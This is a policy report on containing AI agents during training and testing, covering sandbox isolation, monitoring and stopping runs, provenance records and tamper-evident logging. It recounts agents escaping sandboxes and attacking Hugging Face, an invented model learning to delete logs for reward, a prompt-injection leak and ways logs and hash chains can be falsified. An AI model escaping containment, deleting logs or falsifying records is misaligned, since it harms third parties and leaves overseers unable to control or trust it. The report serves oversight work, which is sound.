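Anthropic has cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights. Standing access is permission that stays on even when no one needs it. Limiting it helps protect the weights from both thieves who steal passwords and AI agents that come across them.

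Even a sealed environment usually needs some connections for its operators. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI kept a few for metrics, logging and authentication, then had teams of agents look for weaknesses in them. The agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services", and OpenAI patched the software and tightened the restrictions. An inspector should therefore ask for a list of every supporting service and treat each one as part of the environment's boundary, including those that carry monitoring data.

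### Watching a run and stopping it

The monitor has to run where the agent can't alter it and be able to interrupt the agent. Anthropic built a classifier (a program that sorts events into categories) to detect unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment. When the classifier flags an action, it stops the action from running, ends the task and alerts a person.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For a likely breach of a critical boundary, it pages its safety, security and research teams and expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes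 that the alarm is false.

Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

Even when it works, OpenAI's procedure for stopping a model can take about an hour, half for the alert and half for the decision. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes a system called Control Room that should then halt the model's further output within 35 seconds of a command. It is built into the servers that run the models, so researchers don't have to add a stop mechanism to every experiment.

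The available tests of these arrangements are more encouraging about detecting incidents than about stopping them. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face intrusion through its new monitors, an alert came about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This was a fairly easy test, though, because the monitors' designers had already studied the incident.

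On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and staff cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026).

A developer should name a person on every shift who can stop a run without asking anyone else. In its August plan, OpenAI promises to "clarify decision rights" for pausing work, isolating systems and approving a restart. It also promises a system that ends an evaluation when nobody responds to an alert.

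### Testing the boundary, and testing it again

OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, cover the reinforcement-learning stage. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. According to the Indian Express' summary of the guidelines, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should attack their own sandboxes with saved copies of the model in training, test every service the model could access, and install an alert that automatically pauses a dangerous run. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits it can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

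OpenAI has since made some of this a condition of going ahead. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces the company's statement of 23 October, which makes large-scale automated attacks on the environment part of the safety case for training and evaluation. OpenAI says the attacking agents found no internet route that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. A route could still exist, and the claim depends on both the monitors and the environment's containment.

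It also comes from the company that built the environment. Diario TI reports that outside evaluators have warned they haven't verified all the fixes. Anthropic says it plans an independent review of its incidents with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, but reviewing an incident afterward can't replace having outsiders test the environment beforehand. Outside testers should see the configuration, choose their own methods, and be free to report what they find.

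Testing a sandbox is also risky, because the most realistic test is to have a capable model try to escape. Anthropic advises outside partners to run this test under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The model first examines the configuration, then attempts an escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Partners should also confirm that each task has a solution, because agents given an impossible task often look for workarounds.

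Good test results for an environment soon go out of date, because people add tools, change settings or load stronger models. Anthropic wants its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks, turned the failures it had seen into new tests and rebuilt the safeguards. Tests based on past failures are useful, but a stronger model may find a way around the safeguards that no earlier model tried.

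### What the law requires and what companies have promised

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Under the Code of Practice's security commitment, signatories set a goal that specifies which attackers they intend to stop, including outside criminals and insiders, and maintain the protection until they publish or delete the weights. The Code's measures include sandboxes, but mainly to stop a model from copying its own weights out. The Code focuses less on the risk that an agent attacks a third party without taking its weights.

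The state laws let each large developer set the standard in its own framework. In California, that framework must cover how the company secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". A company could meet that requirement without addressing the network connections of a model under test.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for a system at the High level. A system at the Critical level, the highest on OpenAI's scale, also needs them during development, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains. As with any capability threshold, a developer may recognise that a system has reached the Critical level only after the safeguards were needed. On 7 August 2026, weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model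 might be at that level.

The system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety document that accompanies its release, lists the measures OpenAI then took for Astra and similar models. OpenAI adopted stricter isolation, encrypted saved copies and monitored complete runs. Before internal use, it also required the model to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

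Most of the 2026 promises are binding only if a company writes them into the framework that California enforces. Under OpenAI's framework, published in May 2026, the company applies its processes for assessing and reducing risk to models it has deployed externally, and "in some cases internally" where a model might circumvent oversight. The framework may therefore not cover a research prototype that staff only test. If OpenAI added the August and September commitments to the framework and extended it to every model under test, California could enforce those commitments.

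Common standards may also come from the industry. In the newsletter post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes a plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to form a standards body by early 2027. He is unsure that OpenAI's safety-case plan would be enough, but thinks carrying it out in full would put the company "miles ahead" of current practice.

### An inspector's checklist

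An inspector could turn these steps into tests with clear results. The time limits below are OpenAI's own figures, and the other tests follow from the commitments above. No law yet requires any of these tests.

| Subject | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Threat statement | A dated document names the likely attackers and the most capable model the environment must hold | It covers only thieves, or describes an older model |
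| Copies of the weights | Every copy the inspector finds is encrypted in storage and on the developer's list | A copy is unlisted or unencrypted |
| Standing access | Every account with permanent access has a current owner and a current reason | A former employee's account still works |
| Outbound traffic | A harmless connection attempt from inside the sandbox fails and raises an alert | The attempt succeeds, or fails without an alert |
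| Second barrier | In a supervised copy with the sandbox's own block switched off, the cluster still stops the attempt | The attempt gets out |
| Keys and passwords | A search of the sandbox finds only what the task needs | The search finds an administrator's or a shared credential |
| Detection | A replayed escape raises an alert within 30 minutes | The alert comes later or never |
| Stopping a run | The person on duty stops a run of the inspector's choice, and output ends within 35 seconds of the command | The person needs someone's permission, or output continues |
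| Unanswered alert | The run stops by itself | The run continues until someone responds |
| Outside evaluators | Each evaluator can show a configuration check from before every evaluation | The evaluator checked once, at the start of the contract |
| Retesting | The latest full test is more recent than the latest change to the model, tools or network | Something has changed since the test |

The inspector should choose which run to inspect and when, because a developer that chooses both can rehearse. Even then, passing every check shows only that the known ways out of the environment were closed that day. OpenAI's agents found software flaws that nobody had known about, so no checklist would have listed them. The checklist works best as a minimum, alongside a continuing search for new weaknesses.

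### Does strict isolation cost too much?

Researchers have good reasons to dislike cutting models off from the internet, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) recounts. In September, an OpenAI security engineer complained that people kept telling him to unplug the models, as if it were simple. Training draws on many tools and resources, and thousands of researchers build and change the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that disconnecting AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone.

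OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new controls, and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored (inference is running a model, as opposed to training it). It paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer, and later reported that it had held back its largest run until 28 August. In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Some of this delay probably came from fitting controls to systems already in use. A developer that builds them in from the start should lose less time, though it would still need the extra compute for monitoring.

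Adler's objection is strongest against a complete disconnection, but OpenAI removed only the models' access to the live internet and left its staff some connections to run and monitor experiments. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages where the models practise with browsers and other tools. OpenAI resumed frontier training under these rules on 1 October, within weeks of its engineer's complaint. This shows that the work can continue offline, but not how much slower or worse it is.

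His point about acting alone supports a common rule. Isolation slows the developer, while much of the benefit goes to outsiders whose systems the agents would otherwise attack. A careful company may therefore fall behind a careless one. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for industry-wide standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

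The objection that offline tests are unrealistic is harder to answer. Stored pages don't respond to an agent's actions as a live service does, and OpenAI says only that "most evaluation" can do without the internet. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, developers should track how often models recognise tests and set limits beyond which work cannot proceed.

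Artificial settings can make an accident worse. In Anthropic's July incidents, the evaluators had wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access. Anthropic thinks this may have led the model to doubt that the systems it reached were real. The company now advises testers to replace "You do not have internet access" with "You should not access the internet", which still applies if the sandbox turns out to have internet access.

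Giving a model live internet access does not remove the risk, however. In a separate test that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, the testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorised actions on real systems. For evaluations that need the internet, Anthropic now works with the testers to check whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its permitted scope. A reasonable rule would keep training and tests of dangerous skills offline, and allow live access only for a stated purpose, with a working monitor and a named person ready to stop the run.

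OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a similar progression, with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. Staff can give a model in internal use much more access to the internet and the company's own systems, so some realistic testing can wait until that stage. OpenAI has said it will restore live access in training when better safeguards justify it, but it has not said which improvements would be enough.

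## Recording where a model came from

A safety review covers one particular set of weights. If staff review a model on Monday and load a later saved copy on Thursday, nobody has reviewed the model that is now running. Provenance documentation, the record of a model's origins, lets a developer or an inspector notice the difference. (The word "provenance" also covers labels on AI-generated pictures and text, but those trace a model's output and not the model.)

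Developers rarely build a frontier model in a single training run. They train a base model, fine-tune it several times, and often train another model on its outputs, a method called distillation. Each run also produces saved copies of the model, called checkpoints. The record therefore needs an entry for every run, showing which earlier models it drew on.

| Entry | What it should hold |
|---|---|
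| Data | Sources, collection dates, and the filters that removed material |
| Code and settings | The exact version of the training program and the settings staff chose |
| Parents and teachers | The checkpoint the run started from, and any model whose outputs it learned from |
| Checkpoints | Every saved copy, with its time and its place in the run |
| Reward design | The scoring programs, and which version was in use when |
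| Training environments | The tasks, tools and network permissions the model had |
| Evaluations | The results, and the checkpoint that each test used |
| Approvals | Who approved the run, changes to it, internal use and release |
| Location | Where each copy is stored or running, and who can load it |

If a model was trained with reinforcement learning, an investigator needs the scoring programs and the environments as well as the data and code, because the model learns whatever the scoring program rewards, including things the program's author never intended. The data and code might be enough for a model that only predicted text.

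### Hashes, signatures and bills of materials

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common one, produces a 256-bit hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Because SHA-256 has 2^256 possible values, two different files will practically never share a hash by accident, and nobody knows a practical way to make two that do. An inspector who has the hash of the reviewed copy can hash the copy on the server and check whether the two hashes match.

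However, comparing hashes only shows whether two model files are identical. Compressing a model to run on cheaper chips may barely change its behaviour, but it changes the hash. Hashes therefore can't show that two models are related, so someone has to record the relationship.

A large model consists of many files, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for signing these files together, from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. The signing software hashes each file, lists the hashes, and uses the developer's private key, a secret number, to compute a digital signature over the list. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that exactly this list was signed with the private key.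 They can then hash the files they received and compare the results with the list.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group, recommends signing a model as early as possible and checking the signature just before the model loads into memory. If a developer signs only at publication, an insider could have altered the model after training ended, and the signature would still be valid. Checking just before loading leaves little time to swap the files after the check.

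A signature can also cover a statement about how the developer made the model. The Coalition for Secure AI gives the general form: model X came from process P with inputs I, as attested by identity A. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification that applies this idea to the systems that build ordinary software. A system that follows SLSA has controls against tampering and produces a signed record of how it built a file, including all the inputs (Google security blog, 2023). If each record identifies the parent model by its hash, an investigator can follow the records from a released model back to its base model.

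Software engineers can sometimes check a program's provenance record by rebuilding the program from the listed inputs and getting an identical file. Large training runs rarely repeat exactly, because thousands of chips combine their results in a slightly different order each time. So an inspector usually has to trust the system that made the model's record.

A bill of materials lists a product's components. The main formats are SPDX, which is an international standard, and CycloneDX. Both began as software formats and now have fields for models and data sets. If a company learns that someone has poisoned a data set, it can search its bills of materials for every model that used the data.

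| Technique | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Two files are identical | Who made them, and whether two different files are related |
| OpenSSF signature | A particular key signed exactly these files | Whether the signer was honest, or a thief had the key |
| SLSA record | A known build system recorded these inputs for this file | Whether the inputs were sound and the system itself was secure |
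| SPDX or CycloneDX list | What the developer claims went into the model | Whether the list is true and complete |

None of these techniques shows that a model is safe. A developer can sign a false statement, although the signature will make it hard to deny having made the statement.

Signing is the simplest technique and the furthest along in adoption. NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. But when Maruseac and colleagues introduced the OpenSSF format that June, they were still planning to add fields for training data and hardware, so a model could have a valid signature and no record of its training.

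### Tracing a fault through a family of models

Suppose an invented company releases a small model called Mini. Six weeks later, a customer notices that Mini sometimes deletes log files when it finishes a task. The company's records show four training runs:

1. Base learned to predict text.
2. Code is a fine-tune of Base on programming tasks.
3. Agent is a fine-tune of Code on long tasks with software tools.
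4. Mini is a new, smaller network trained on Agent's transcripts.

The company writes a test of 200 tasks and runs it on the final checkpoint of each model that can attempt them. Mini deletes logs in 38 tasks, Agent in 46 and Code in none. Mini therefore probably learned the habit from Agent, which picked it up during its own run.

Agent's run produced 16 checkpoints. If the fault persists once it appears, the company can find where it entered by testing the middle checkpoint and repeatedly halving the range, which takes log₂ 16 = 4 tests. Checkpoint 8 is clean, 12 is faulty, 10 is clean and 11 is faulty, so the fault appeared between checkpoints 10 and 11.

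According to the record, the only change staff made in that stretch was to add a training environment whose scoring program gave points for leaving no stray files behind. A model could earn those points by deleting logs. To test whether the environment caused the deletions, the company restarts training from checkpoint 10 without it. If the deletions don't appear, the environment was probably the cause. The test repeats about a sixteenth of the run and requires the company to have kept the checkpoint and the training program's internal state.

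The same record shows which other models need checking.

| Other model | Connection with the fault | Check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Support, fine-tuned from Agent's final checkpoint | It inherited Agent's weights | Yes, first |
| Search, from a separate family but trained on some of Agent's transcripts | It may have learned to imitate the deletions | Yes |
| Birch, with no parent or teacher in common | It trained in the same environment | Yes |
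| Legal, fine-tuned from Agent's checkpoint 9 | Its parent predates the change | Only if its own run used the environment or Agent's later outputs |

A record limited to parent models would have led the company to Support but missed Search and Birch.

Real faults will often be harder to trace. A fault may build up gradually, depend on several changes at once, or occur so rarely that the test misses it. If a model deletes logs in 1% of tasks, the chance of seeing no deletion in 200 tasks is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so checkpoint 10 could have the fault even though the test found no deletions. The record narrows the search, but the company still needs experiments to find the cause.

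### What the EU requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. Annex XI of the AI Act sets the minimum contents of this documentation. Its first section covers the model's design, training process, data, computing power and energy use. The second section applies to models with systemic risk and adds evaluation results, adversarial testing, and adaptations such as fine-tuning.

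The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes a *Model Documentation Form* with fields for a secure hash, the names of parent models, the stages of training, the reasons for the main design choices, and the methods for obtaining and cleaning data. Under the Code, signatories protect this documentation from unintended alterations, update it as the model changes, and keep the old versions until ten years after the model goes on the market.

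The form would only partly help in Mini's case. Its field for parent models covers only those already on the EU market, so the company can write "N/A" if it never released Base, Code or Agent. Agent should still appear elsewhere, because the developer must also describe any models it used to generate training data. The recommended length for describing the whole training process is 400 words, which leaves little room to mention a change to one scoring program between two checkpoints.

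A developer that offers its model only as an online service can give a web address instead of a hash, and the weights behind that address may change. The form has no fields for checkpoints, versions of the scoring programs, approvals or the location of copies. Signatories need to have the documentation ready only when they put the model on the market, so an investigator looking into a model's escape during testing might find no form.

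When several companies build on one another's models, the documentation is spread among them. According to the European Commission, a company that modifies a model heavily enough to become its provider has to document only the modification. Developers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the technical documentation requirement.

Every provider must also publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the provider to name large public data sets and the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, measured by the amount of content. The provider must also name any models on the market whose outputs it trained on, and describe any others. If it trains the model further on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a significant change.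 Providers that fail to comply can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The summary mainly helps people enforce their rights, especially copyright. It would rarely help anyone trace a fault, because it doesn't include the exact mix of data.

An investigator gets even less information under US law. California requires a transparency report at release, but someone investigating Mini would not learn from it that Agent existed.

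### How complete the documents are

The best evidence so far concerns the public summaries. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) looked for these summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft, and scored each of the five on up to 242 points. Transparency scores, which covered clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, ranged from 33% for Microsoft's Phi-4 to 93% for Apertus, a family of Swiss models. Microsoft answered one question about its data with a sentence about complying with privacy law.

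The EU could not fine anyone at the time, and developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish. The large companies' results may therefore have improved. Some small developers scored highly, which suggests that the template is workable, although an open project has fewer secrets to protect than a commercial laboratory.

Even the better summaries left gaps in the record of a model's origins. Hugging Face's summary for SmolLM3 gave no details of the earlier model it was based on. Bielik, a Polish model, is a fine-tune of a Mistral model for which the researchers could find no summary.

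Voluntary documentation is also patchy. Blankvoort and colleagues cite an analysis of 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face, which found that only 44.2% of models had a documentation page. Outsiders can't run a similar study of the EU's documentation because it is confidential.

### Whose agent was it?

Unlike the company that made Mini, the victim of an attack by an AI agent has a record of the damage but doesn't know which developer or model to look at. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it. The public learned five days later, when OpenAI came forward, that the agent ran on OpenAI's models.

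The victim of an attack can start with the network address it came from, but that may lead only to a cloud company or to someone else's hijacked machine. The cloud company knows its customer but may refuse to name them without a legal order. The developer can then compare the time and target of the attack with its logs to find the run, and use its provenance records to identify the exact copy of the model. Each step works only if someone kept the right record and is willing to share it.

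One remedy is to give agents identifiers. *Visibility into AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, proposes identifiers that would let other parties know they are dealing with an AI agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes separate channels for agents' traffic. A scheme described in AI Frontiers would tie each agent to a legally responsible person through a pseudonym, so that the person's identity need not appear in every transaction. The scheme would also have to track agents that split into several versions or merge with others.

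These schemes work best when agents cooperate. An agent that breaks in with a stolen password has no reason to present its own identifier, and it might present another agent's. The developer's network could instead attach the identifier at a gateway the agent can't alter, but that fails if the agent finds another way out. More simply, developers could register the network addresses they use for testing, along with a contact who answers at any hour. This wouldn't cover every escape, but it would let some victims find the developer without searching through cloud companies.

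GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that legislators require more reliable attribution of agents and specify which data developers must preserve. The second requirement supports the first, because an identifier that leads a victim to the right company is of limited use if the company has deleted the checkpoint.

### Secrets, copyright and unread paperwork

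Training methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and a full provenance record contains nearly enough detail to reproduce them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving government details of training runs, including reward functions, while giving other developers and independent experts only information about risks and safeguards. The EU also requires its authorities to keep such information confidential.

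This protects developers from their competitors, but a government archive of every company's training methods would be an obvious target for spies. A developer could instead keep the records itself and deposit only their hashes with the authority. The hashes would not disclose the methods. After an incident, the authority could ask for the records and check that nobody had altered them since the deposit, but it couldn't tell whether the original records were accurate.

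The copyright objection is harder to answer. A precise list of training data may become evidence against the company that wrote it, so the company has a reason to keep it vague. The EU's template reduces this legal risk by not requiring a list of individual works, and its section on commercially licensed data requires little more than the type of content. But an investigator looking for poisoned documents may need the individual files, and even if the AI Office keeps what it receives confidential, a court could still order a company to produce its own records. If the law required companies to keep these records, careful companies would at least not be the only ones at risk.

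Critics also doubt that anyone will read all these records. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, favour much more safety documentation but cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance left serious problems in place. A form full of general descriptions could easily do the same.

The objection applies less to records that software produces as it trains a model. The software already has to load a specific checkpoint, data and settings, so saving that information takes little extra work, and nobody needs to read it until something goes wrong. People still have to write down approvals and the reasons for design choices. An inspector could test the whole record by choosing a running model at random and giving the developer a day to trace it back to its base model, listing the hash of every parent and the name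 of everyone who approved a run.

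## Keeping logs from which an incident can be reconstructed

Provenance records can identify the model an agent ran on, but an investigator needs logs to find out what the agent did during a particular run. Software has to write most of these logs while the agent is working, because nobody can recover an unsaved command later.

### What to record

In 2025, security researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak a user's private data. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the public advisories do not establish the cause. The model may have mistaken the attacker's instructions for the user's, or it may have recognised that they were not the user's and followed them anyway. The two faults probably need different fixes. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the email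 as Copilot received it, the prompts that followed and the model's reasoning.

Ezell and colleagues look for causes in three places. The first is the system, meaning its training, its standing instructions and the code around the model. The second is the context, meaning the task, the tools and the information the agent received. The third is the agent's own errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. Records of the model's reasoning and actions, with their times and identifiers, help to find causes in all three places. The table adapts their list to a developer's tests.

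| Record | What to save | Where to save it from |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The task, standing instructions, and every web page or tool result the model received | The server that runs the model |
| Reasoning | The full text, before anything shortens or filters it | The same server |
| Tool calls as issued | The exact command the model wrote, even if the software rejected it | The same server |
| Tool calls as executed | The command that ran, its result and any error | The machine that ran it |
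| Network traffic | Destination, time and volume, and the content where possible | A gateway outside the sandbox |
| Credentials | The key or account, and how the agent got it | The login service |
| Model version | The checkpoint's hash, the settings and the version of the surrounding code | The server, when the model loads |
| Approvals | Who approved exactly which action, and when | The system that grants permission |
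| Alerts | The alert, who saw it, what they decided and why | The monitoring system |

Each command needs two log entries, one for what the model wrote and one for what ran, because the two may differ. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in SWE-agent, a widely used harness (the program that passes messages between a model and its tools, and usually writes the transcript). SWE-agent accepts only one tool call at a time, so when a model sent three at once, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies for this reason or because of an invalid argument in 19 of 28 runs with one model, yet the saved transcripts looked complete.

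The model's reasoning is useful for finding leads, but Ezell and colleagues note that it doesn't always match how the model reached its answer. They also recommend saving the state of a tool before, during and after the agent uses it. For a test agent, that could mean saving the files on a server before and after the agent logged in.

Approvals are easy to record badly. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation under an employee's name, but the server that issues permissions had none covering that recipient and attachment. The confirmation shows only that someone using the employee's account clicked a button, or that the agent's software recorded a click. Even a proper permission can't show what the person understood when granting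 it. Zhao also finds that the minimum log fields in a draft internet standard for agents' identities include the action requested but omit details such as the recipient. An investigator could therefore learn that an agent had sent an email without learning to whom.

### The incident register

Logs record events whether or not anything went wrong. A developer also needs an incident register, a much shorter list in which staff enter incidents and near misses. Each entry should give the date, the model, what happened, how serious it was, the cause if known, who is responsible for the repair, and where to find the logs.

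*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes analyzing one incident from looking for patterns across many. Looking for patterns depends on the register. Suppose five agents in five unrelated tests each try a password they found on the same internal server, and all five fail to log in. An engineer might reasonably ignore such a minor event in any one log, but five entries in a register would show that the server was the common factor. Collecting incidents doesn't reduce risk by itself, so somebody still has to read the register and fix the server.

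METR wants AI companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and investigate the worst cases in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By May 2026 it had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. A note from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, says many companies already gather complaints, bug reports and flagged model flaws. It adds that product liability may make companies warier of collecting incidents as such.

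An incident register with two entries in a year may mean that few incidents occurred or that staff didn't record them all. An inspector can test this by picking 20 serious alerts from the raw logs and checking whether they appear in the register.

### Making later edits visible

People who caused an incident may want to change the log afterwards, and so may an agent. A hash chain makes such changes visible. Each entry carries the hash of the entry before it, so its own hash depends on everything earlier in the log. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents are allowed to do, computes it like this:

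hash of entry n = SHA-256(hash of entry n − 1, the number n, contents of entry n)

Suppose a log has 1,000 entries and an intruder alters entry 400. The entry's contents no longer match its hash. If the intruder recalculates that hash, entry 401 still contains the old one. The intruder therefore has to recalculate every hash from entry 400 to entry 1,000, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The forged chain is then consistent, and nobody can detect the change from the log alone.

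The remedy is to deposit the latest hash with an outside party, such as a regulator or a time-stamping service. A forged chain will then end in a different hash from the one the outside party holds. If a developer deposits a hash every hour, at most the last hour's entries can be rewritten undetected. Without the deposit, people have to trust whoever runs the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) acknowledges this about append-only logs, which accept new entries but no changes.

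The technique is well established. *NovaFabric* (2026), another system for recording agents' runs, traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. Certificate Transparency, the public record of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, applies a related method across the internet.

A hash chain protects a false entry just as well as a true one. Dai and colleagues added a chain to the coding harness aider and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which combines hash chains with outside deposits, protects the events that reach the recorder, but its goals expressly exclude ensuring that every event does.

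### A second record outside the agent's reach

Zhao proves that better checking of a single log can't solve this problem. An agent might make two permitted connections on Monday, then two permitted connections and a forbidden one on Tuesday. If its software doesn't log the forbidden connection, the two days produce equivalent logs. Any method that reads only those logs must give the same verdict for both days, so if it correctly clears Monday, it also wrongly clears Tuesday.

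A second record, written by something the agent doesn't control, can distinguish the two days. The gateway's log would show three connections on Tuesday. Investigators should check each log against the other, because an event found only in the gateway's log suggests that the agent left it out, and the agent may have invented an event that appears only in its own log. A match is informative only if every relevant action has to pass through the gateway.

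Dai and colleagues tested this with a ledger in which their sandbox recorded the traffic between harness and model. They fixed the rules for comparison in advance and then altered 66 records. The comparison caught 64 of them and flagged none of 84 clean records. It also caught 109 of 115 altered records in five formats, from runs with a different model. These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and no agent was trying to interfere with the ledger, so I expect worse results from a test that lasts for days. Even so, the method is much better than current practice. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

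A frontier developer usually owns the model, the harness and the gateway. If a separate security team runs the gateway, and neither the agent nor the researchers can get its passwords, the record is protected from both. This doesn't prevent the company itself from falsifying everything, so investigators also need outside records, such as those of the cloud provider or the victim.

### Storing logs costs less than reading them

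Consider an invented test with 10,000 agents, each producing 2 million tokens.

- Tokens: 10,000 × 2 million = 20 billion
- Storage, at 4 bytes a token: 80 gigabytes
- Words, at 0.75 words a token: 15 billion
- Reading time, at 250 words a minute: 60 million minutes, or 1 million hours

Eighty gigabytes of logs would fit on a phone and cost about $19 a year to store, at an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month. Reading them once would take 500 people a year of full-time work, which would cost $50 million at $50 an hour.

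The real log would be larger, partly because an agent's software often resends the whole history to the model at each step. If a run has 200 steps and the log saves the full prompt every time, it could hold up to about 100 times as much text, or 8 terabytes for the test. Network captures and disk copies add more. But even a log 1,000 times the estimated size would cost only about $19,000 a year to store, so cost is a poor reason for a developer to discard the logs of a dangerous test.

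Reading a random sample takes less time, but each run still takes 100 hours to read. If 1% of the agents broke into something, a sample of 300 runs would include at least one of them about 95% of the time and take 30,000 hours to read. If only one agent did, the chance of finding it would be 3%. Random samples are good for estimating how common a fault is, but investigators looking for a rare event do better to start with the runs in which the gateway recorded an unexpected connection. They can then read a few of the other runs to see what this filter missed.

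AI systems can read the full logs. When METR reviewed the Hugging Face intrusion, it could use up to 400 million tokens a minute of OpenAI's capacity (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). At that speed, one pass through the invented test would take 50 minutes, but a proper investigation needs many passes. METR used about $400,000 worth of free credits over six days to study some 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages. At the same spending per transcript, investigating the invented test would cost about $3 million, though METR's transcripts were often longer.

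It is harder to know whether to believe the results. One of METR's AI reviewers initially missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two data sets. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes METR's chief scientist as calling the reviewers "very credulous", and the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed them. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and couldn't rule out that it had lied. METR thinks a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that people alone couldn't have done the work in the time available.

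Dai and colleagues tested three AI models as reviewers of agent transcripts. The models correctly named the fault an agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs, but they were much worse at recognising a falsified transcript.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
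| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

If 100 of the 10,000 transcripts in the invented test were false, the error rates in the first row would produce 49 correct flags and 495 wrong ones. The models also described too many of their citations as resting on more than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

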